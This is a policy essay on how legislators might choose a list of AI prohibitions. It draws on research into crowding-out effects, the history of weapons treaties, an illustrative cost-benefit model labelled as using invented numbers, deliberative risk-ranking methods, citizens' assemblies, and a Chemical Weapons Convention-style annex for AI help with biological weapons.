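A green nudge reduced support for a carbon tax, while a bag charge increased support for a bottle charge. One plausible explanation is that the nudge and the tax claim to do the same job, so people who have one may think they don't need the other. People don't expect a bag charge to reduce the number of bottles. By that reasoning, a ban on nudifiers is unlikely to weaken support for a rule on biological weapons. A voluntary promise to test models for hacking skills could do more to weaken support for a strict cyber ban, because it appears to solve the same problem. But if voters think of "AI" as a single problem that any AI law fixes, even a nudifier ban could reduce support for the other rules.

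### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who worry about crowding out in AI have mostly argued the reverse, that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

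The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than existential ones throughout. The result closest to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where the extinction group rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

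These experiments are good, but they address a slightly different question from the one a drafter faces. They measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, which can't tell us how a parliament will spend its next session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The published analysis also tests only whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms. An easy ban would usually deal with present harms, so a drafter needs to know whether attention to those harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Someone could check this using Hoes and Gilardi's public data, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms.

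*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers policy as well as opinion and finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported", since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But total attention to AI was growing too, and when it grows, both subjects can get more coverage without displacing each other. That may become harder once the total stops growing.

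Campaigns on easy issues might even win supporters for harder ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work in advocacy or campaign communications. Raising concern is also only a first step, since a parent who joins a campaign over chatbots and teenagers may leave when it turns to limits on computing.

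### Can a failed rule be useful?

The case for early bans is stronger in the history of weapons. A 2025 study in *International Affairs* examined three attempts to control a weapon before armies had used it widely.

In 1868 Russia persuaded 18 other European states to give up bullets that exploded inside the body. The agreement was narrow and applied only to wars among its members. In the 1890s Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded on impact instead of exploding, and argued that the rule didn't cover them. Other governments answered that the wounds were much the same. They banned expanding bullets in 1899, citing the earlier agreement as part of their case, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

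Bombing from the air is the hardest case for the study's argument. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 several powers saw military promise in aircraft, and most refused to renew the ban. Lawyers drafted stricter rules in 1923, but governments never adopted them, and in the Second World War both sides bombed cities on a huge scale. Even so, the League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1977 governments agreed on detailed protections for civilians under air attack.

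Campaigners against blinding lasers could draw on many existing rules. In the 1980s most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, and there were no victims to photograph. The ICRC published a pamphlet linking lasers to soldiers blinded by gas in 1918, and appealed to the old principle against unnecessary suffering. In early 1995 two laser weapons that could be used against people went on sale, which made the threat harder to dismiss. Governments agreed to the ban that year.

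The study concludes that people should judge an early rule both by what it prevents and by what later drafters build from it. On this view, even the failed rules on bombing were useful because they kept the subject within the scope of the law.

It is a reasonable account of how lawyers work, but the researchers have only three cases, which they chose themselves. Their test is also very hard to fail, because 78 years passed between the balloon ban and the 1977 agreement, and some later rule will usually turn up in that much time. They have no comparison group of weapons that lacked an early rule, so we can't tell whether governments would have protected civilians in 1977 anyway. They also acknowledge research by Giovanni Mantilla suggesting that states sometimes accept a weak agreement to deflect pressure for a strong one, which is crowding out among governments.

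The 1980 conventional weapons treaty restricted mines and napalm but not cluster munitions. Mines and cluster munitions later got full bans, but napalm never did. In these three cases, an early partial rule was neither necessary for a later ban nor enough to produce one.

### From mines to cluster munitions

The link between the two full bans is much easier to trace. In 1996, after talks in Geneva had failed to deal adequately with anti-personnel mines, Canada challenged other governments to agree on a ban within a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions*, the same forum failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, and Norway began a similar process outside it. On 30 May 2008, 107 countries agreed on a treaty in Dublin. Ken Rutherford, co-founder of the survivors' organisation Survivor Corps, wrote that the treaty used some of the mine treaty's language and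 that many of the same advocates had led the campaign for it.

Dozens of governments went from firmly defending cluster munitions to accepting a comprehensive ban between 2006 and the end of 2008, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*.

Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 also helped bring about the treaty banning them, though people who took part disagree about how much, and Norwegian officials had wanted a treaty before that war. A scandal over cluster munitions in Lebanon in 1978 had produced no rule. By 2006 campaigners had an earlier treaty to copy and knew how to negotiate without the great powers. The Cold War had also ended, so the earlier treaty may not explain all of the difference, but the comparison is some of the best evidence that one ban can help another.

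This evidence also comes from two very similar weapons, mines and cluster munitions, since an unexploded bomblet works much like a mine. Human Rights Watch (2011) claims that elements of the mine process were soon used in campaigns for the International Criminal Court and against the use of child soldiers. As a leading member of the mine campaign, it has an interest in claiming that wider influence. An article from Just Security recommends the cluster munitions process as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but governments have not yet tried it.

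### Which prediction fits AI better?

The evidence suggests that early AI bans probably help later ones, but only if the two are similar. The bag charge also helped only similar measures. In 2026, EU legislators were able to add sexual images to an existing list of bans instead of writing a new law, but that list still doesn't cover cyberattacks or weapons.

The nudifier clause about reasonable safety measures is probably the most useful thing a drafter could carry over to a harder ban. A ban on social scoring is much less useful to someone writing a rule about self-replication.

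An easy ban could reduce public support for a harder one or take up the legislative time it needs. The loss of support looks like the smaller danger, and campaigners can reduce it by being honest about what the easy ban leaves undone. The loss of legislative time is more plausible but almost unstudied for AI. The package that banned nudifiers also delayed other parts of the AI Act, but the delays were proposed before the ban, so the ban can't have been the original reason for them. The ban may have made the package easier to vote for.

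A survey in the style of Hagmann's could test the effect on the public. Some participants would consider a ban on models with Critical cyber skills by itself, and others would consider it alongside a nudifier ban or a voluntary testing scheme. The groups would need to be large. If about half of people support the cyber ban, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* is roughly

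*n* ≈ 4 / *d*²

Reliably detecting a change of five percentage points takes 1,600 people per group. Hagmann's groups of 100 to 200 were large enough to reliably detect only changes of about 14 to 20 points or more.

If Congress passes Casar's "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, researchers could test the effect on legislative effort by checking whether his wider bill then gains or loses sponsors. Over a longer period, they could follow the twenty jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues to see whether those with more prohibitions on specific uses of AI are quicker to adopt rules on dangerous capabilities. Governments that favor regulating AI will tend to adopt both, which would make early bans look more helpful than they are. The fairest comparison would use countries that passed their first ban because of a scandal, rather than because a regulator was eager to act.

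## How can a list be chosen that weighs both?

A drafter could start from the earlier comparison of bans on impersonation and on Critical cyber skills, which multiplied the harm each would avert by its chance of adoption. The model below splits the harm averted into three parts. It is an illustration made for this reference, not an established method, and all its numbers are invented. It values an attempt to win a ban at

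*V* = *H* × *s* × *c* × *a*

where *H* is the hazard's expected harm per year, *s* is the share of that harm that passes through the banned act, *c* is the proportion by which an adopted ban would cut the act, and *a* is the chance of adoption.

Suppose an easy ban would deal with a salient hazard, and a hard ban would deal with the hazard that experts rank first.

| | Easy ban | Hard ban |
|---|---|---|
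| Expected harm, *H* | 10 | 100 |
| Share through the banned act, *s* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cut in the act, *c* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of adoption, *a* | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Value of seeking the ban, *V* | 3.36 | 0.9 |

The easy ban is worth almost four times as much, although its hazard does a tenth as much harm. The hard ban becomes worth more if its chance of adoption rises above about 37%, or if its hazard turns out to do more than about 373 units of harm. A scandal could change the chance of adoption within months, as the EU's ban on nudifier apps suggests.

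The drafter can also change the wording. Adding an exception for developers who take reasonable safety measures might lower the hard ban's *c* from 0.3 to 0.2, because some developers would qualify for the exception and still sell a dangerous model. But companies would resist the weaker ban less, so *a* might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The weaker ban would then be worth 2.4, compared with 0.9 for the original.

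Some bans can be justified without this calculation. If social scoring wrongs the people it scores, a government has a reason to forbid it no matter how small the expected harm is.

### Spillovers, lost benefits and an uncertain *H*

Adopting the easy ban may change the hard ban's prospects. If it changes the hard ban's chance of adoption by *δ*, the value of seeking the easy ban becomes

*V* = 0.7 × (4.8 + 9*δ*)

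where 4.8 is the harm the easy ban would prevent if adopted and 9 is the equivalent for the hard ban. The worst the easy ban can do is destroy the hard ban's entire 10% chance, which makes *δ* −0.1 and *V* 2.73. The easy ban would still be worth seeking. But if the top-ranked hazard did 1,000 units of harm, the 9 would become 90, and losing just over five percentage points of the hard ban's chance would cancel everything the easy ban achieved. The evidence suggests that spillovers between dissimilar measures are small, but a small spillover can matter a great deal if the other hazard is large enough.

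A ban also ends whatever good the act was doing. If the act brings benefits *B* each year and the ban destroys a share *k* of them, then

*V* = *a* × (*Hsc* − *kB*)

*B* is close to zero for a sexual image made without consent, but it could be large for a model that finds security flaws. Law-abiding security staff would stop using a banned model, while many criminals would find another one. If *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the hard ban does more harm than good once *B* exceeds 10. In that case, a campaign that made the ban more likely to be adopted would make things worse.

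The least reliable number is *H*. Suppose experts think the top-ranked hazard is equally likely to do 10, 100 or 1,000 units of harm. With the middle figure, the hard ban's value is 0.9, as before. With the average, 370, it rises to 3.33, almost the same as the easy ban's 3.36. The choice between the bans would depend on how much weight the drafter gave to a one-in-three chance of the highest figure.

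Jackson and colleagues explain why a better figure is hard to get. Databases of security flaws usually don't record whether AI helped an attacker. As criminals start using AI in ways nobody notices, researchers will also lose their record of what attacks look like without it. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they struggle to give good estimates without data to check them against.

One method the paper reviews splits an attack into steps, and experts estimate how much a model would improve an attacker's odds of success at each. A computer then simulates many attacks to produce a range for annual damage instead of a single figure. The steps also help in choosing a ban, because a rule aimed at a step most attackers can't avoid will have a high *s*.

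An error by a factor of two in each of the four terms could change *V* by a factor of 16, so the model is better for finding which number a decision depends on than for ranking twenty proposals.

### Ranking risks by deliberation

The model takes *H* as given, but people disagree about what counts as harm. A group at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method that gives lay people the technical facts and lets them decide how much dread or unfairness should count. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, found that most earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently, made them hard to compare, and never tested whether the rankings were reproducible.

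In the Carnegie Mellon method, researchers describe every hazard on the same kind of summary sheet, which covers deaths and injuries as well as qualities from the psychometric studies. Participants read the sheets and rank the hazards by overall judgement. They also say how much each quality should count, and the researchers use these weights to calculate a second ranking. Participants compare the two rankings, discuss them in groups and can change their minds.

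The weights help people see what they disagree about. Suppose hazard A scores 0.9 for deaths and 0.2 for lack of control, while hazard B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who gives deaths 80% of the weight gets 0.76 for A and 0.58 for B. Someone who weights the two equally gets 0.55 for A and 0.70 for B. They accept the same facts but rank the hazards in opposite orders, so more data won't settle their argument.

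In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tried the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent for both individuals and groups. That suggests the participants had a fairly stable idea of riskiness and weren't just reacting to how the question was asked.

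Researchers have since used the method with lay people as well as risk managers. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* applied it to accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared its results with those of a nationally representative American survey and found that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This is encouraging for AI, because the public's answers about it vary so much with the wording of the question.

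The method's main weakness for choosing bans is that it only puts risks in order. The US Department of Homeland Security considered using it to compare threats as different as terrorism and invasive species. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* objects that a ranking doesn't show how large the risks are. If loss of control ranked first and cyberattacks second, a drafter would still need to know whether their values of *H* were 100 and 99 or 100 and 1.

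The people who write the summary sheets also have a lot of influence over the ranking. A sheet on school bus accidents can give a figure for annual deaths, but one on loss of control would have to give a range from no deaths to human extinction. Participants might rank that hazard very differently depending on which end of the range they read first. Two teams with opposing views could write separate sheets, and the organisers could check whether the ranking changes with the sheet used.

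### What happens when the public deliberates about AI?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls also give people information and time to consider it, but they usually ask for policy opinions instead of a ranking. Several have dealt with AI.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in November 2025. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to attend. The organisers picked 40 of them by a weighted draw that balanced age, sex, education and politics.

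In the survey taken before the assembly met, 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Ninety percent thought an AI system should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. None of the assembly's 20 proposals was an outright ban on a use or behaviour of AI. They included a federal AI office, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for works made by humans, and a task force on cybercrime. The participants came closest to a ban in their preamble, where they wrote that they did not want AI to make decisions in their place.

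By the end, participants on average saw AI more favourably than before. They rated the organisers as highly neutral, giving EPFL 9.8 out of 11. But the main expert speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, and one proposal was for lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. Participants may have sincerely wanted that, but a host with no stake in the answer would have been better.

The speakers and materials probably matter a good deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people at Harvard heard arguments about AI and extinction. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% then raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The event was not a balanced deliberation and covered a narrower subject than the Swiss assembly, so the two results don't conflict. But an organiser who wanted a particular list of bans could try to get it by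 choosing who speaks.

*People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports a deliberative poll in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) in November 2025. Participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent needed their approval before finalising an action. Companies including Meta and Microsoft took part in the project, and outside academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. These are questions for a product team and would be unlikely to produce a list of prohibitions.

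Taiwan's deliberation was closer to lawmaking. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that 447 citizens met in March 2024 to discuss what to do about deepfakes and false information. A set of Japanese notes, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes official figures showing that after deliberating, 85.5% of participants supported large fines for platforms that harm the integrity of information through AI. Support was only 4.4 points lower than before the deliberation.

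Apart from the Harvard event, these results fit the surveys in which people preferred strict rules to bans. But they are weak evidence about prohibitions, because none of the organisers seems to have asked participants which uses or behaviours to outlaw. A better test would describe about ten candidate bans, some easy and some technical, and measure support before and after discussion. It would also need a control group, because a hacking story in the news that week could change opinion by itself. In October 2025, the Stanford lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273 people who did not take part.

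If support for a ban stayed at 90% after people had heard the best arguments against it, a drafter could be much more confident that the act is obviously unacceptable. If support for a limit on hacking ability rose sharply after a similar discussion, the drafter would learn that unfamiliarity had been holding support down. But this wouldn't raise the limit's chance of adoption by much, because ministers answer to millions of voters who took no part in the discussion.

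Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, suggests a sensible limit on an assembly's role. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information.

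### A plain sentence with a technical annex

A law can similarly pair a prohibition that anyone can understand with an annex that experts keep up to date, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for toxic chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons under any circumstances and defines them by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It lets the convention forbid chlorine as a weapon but not in water treatment.

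A separate annex sorts particular chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals that industry uses in smaller amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check, but a poison on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon.

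In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichoks weren't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using one as a weapon already broke the convention. Members added them in November 2019 without having to renegotiate the treaty. A technical change to the schedules goes through if no member objects within 90 days, and if one does, a conference of all the members decides.

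The general purpose criterion also has a weak point because someone has to decide what counts as a permitted purpose. Law enforcement is one such purpose. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Members did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such chemicals into the air does not count as law enforcement.

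### Applying the design to biological weapons

Help with biological weapons suits this design because it is repellent but hard to define. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a ban on AI answers that could help malicious actors develop such weapons. One suggested safeguard was to stop models from producing molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make a weapon. Read strictly, that safeguard could stop a model from helping with much ordinary medical research.

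A version for the public could be simpler: *Nobody may supply an AI system that substantially helps people make or spread a biological weapon.* Most voters would understand it, and few would need persuading. The treaty that bans biological weapons defines them by purpose, so the prohibition could include the same exception for protective and peaceful work. Several Athens participants wanted to build on existing treaties in this way, partly because a new one might be weaker.

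Experts would then write the annex, which could copy the three schedules:

| Chemical schedule | Equivalent AI help | What the supplier might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Little use except as weapons | Instructions with almost no peaceful purpose | Make the system refuse everyone |
| Limited peaceful use | Advice on work that only a few specialised laboratories do | Answer verified users and keep records |
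| Made in large quantities | Ordinary biology and medicine | Answer freely, but watch for suspicious patterns |

The annex would also have to define "substantially". Jackson and colleagues complain that the similar phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but has no number that a regulator could enforce. Researchers could get a number by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and comparing those who have an AI system with those who have only the internet. They might need up to 400 people in each group to reliably detect an improvement of ten percentage points. Nobody could run a trial that large for every new model, so the annex would have to rely on quicker tests by experts, with an occasional trial to check that the tests predict real ability.

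How much help is too much is partly a value judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to make a weapon and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding. The country should expect one attack a century. A model that tripled everyone's chance would raise that to one every 33 years. Legislators or a citizens' assembly can decide whether the model's benefits justify that increase. Experts can then estimate what test result would correspond to the limit they set, but only roughly, because every number in the calculation would be uncertain.

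The annex would need updating much faster than the chemical schedules. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after warning that it might have Critical cyber skills, well within the convention's 90-day waiting period. A standing panel could make urgent changes at once, which would lapse after six months unless ministers confirmed them. Only the legislature could change the public sentence. Work on something like an annex has begun for chemical weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the OPCW started a list of possible AI misuse risks in March 2026.

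Several groups could abuse the panel's discretion. AI companies would supply much of its data and many of its experts, and could press for a definition of "substantial" that their models would always pass. Large companies might prefer rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. A government could exempt its own biodefence laboratories, much as Russia relied on the exception for law enforcement, or use the annex to restrict research it disliked for other reasons. Specialists in biological weapons might set the limit too low because they focus on that one risk.

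Publishing the panel's reasons and its members' financial interests would help, as would a right to challenge its decisions in court. But part of the annex would have to stay secret, because a precise list of the answers that a model must refuse could show an attacker which ones matter. By contrast, listing sarin publicly does no harm, because knowing that it is dangerous doesn't help anyone make it. The public would have to rely on a few auditors with security clearance to check the secret part.

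The design could still change the result of the model above. If stating the hard ban in a plain sentence raised its chance of adoption from 10% to 40%, and nothing else changed, its value would rise to 3.6, just above the easy ban's 3.36. Nobody knows whether plainer wording would have that large an effect. A poll that gave half its respondents the plain sentence and half a technical version would be a cheap first test.

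### A short list beside thresholds

Legislators could also ban a few obvious cases and set capability thresholds for everything else. The bans might cover sexual images made without consent, AI authority over nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach.

This is probably the easiest of the four procedures to adopt, because it outlaws only what people already dislike and lets companies keep selling useful models. But it leaves the most severe hazards under the weaker kind of rule. If the thresholds are vague or never enforced, this procedure produces the list that critics complain about.

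The worst problem is who sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems comparable to an employee's. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, reply that evaluators engaged by a company and using its own definition of risk can't reassure its rivals. They think each developer in the AI race would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, so a credible outside witness matters more than a promise. They propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly could decide how much risk is tolerable, but it would still need specialists to measure the risk.

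Legislators could instead define the threshold by harm. Jackson and colleagues point to California's SB 53, which concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anyone can understand and debate those figures, unlike a score on a hacking test. But somebody still has to estimate whether a particular model could contribute to that much harm, so the uncertainty about *H* remains.

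The Athens participants also discussed triggers that would automatically tighten restrictions, and could stop development entirely, when a model reached a specified ability. They did not define these triggers. They noted that AI systems are already helping to improve other AI systems, so some people would consider any limit on self-improvement arbitrary.

Even an arbitrary trigger could change the default when people disagree. A law could require work on a model with Critical skills to stop until an outside body judged the safeguards good enough. The model would then stay switched off during any dispute or delay.
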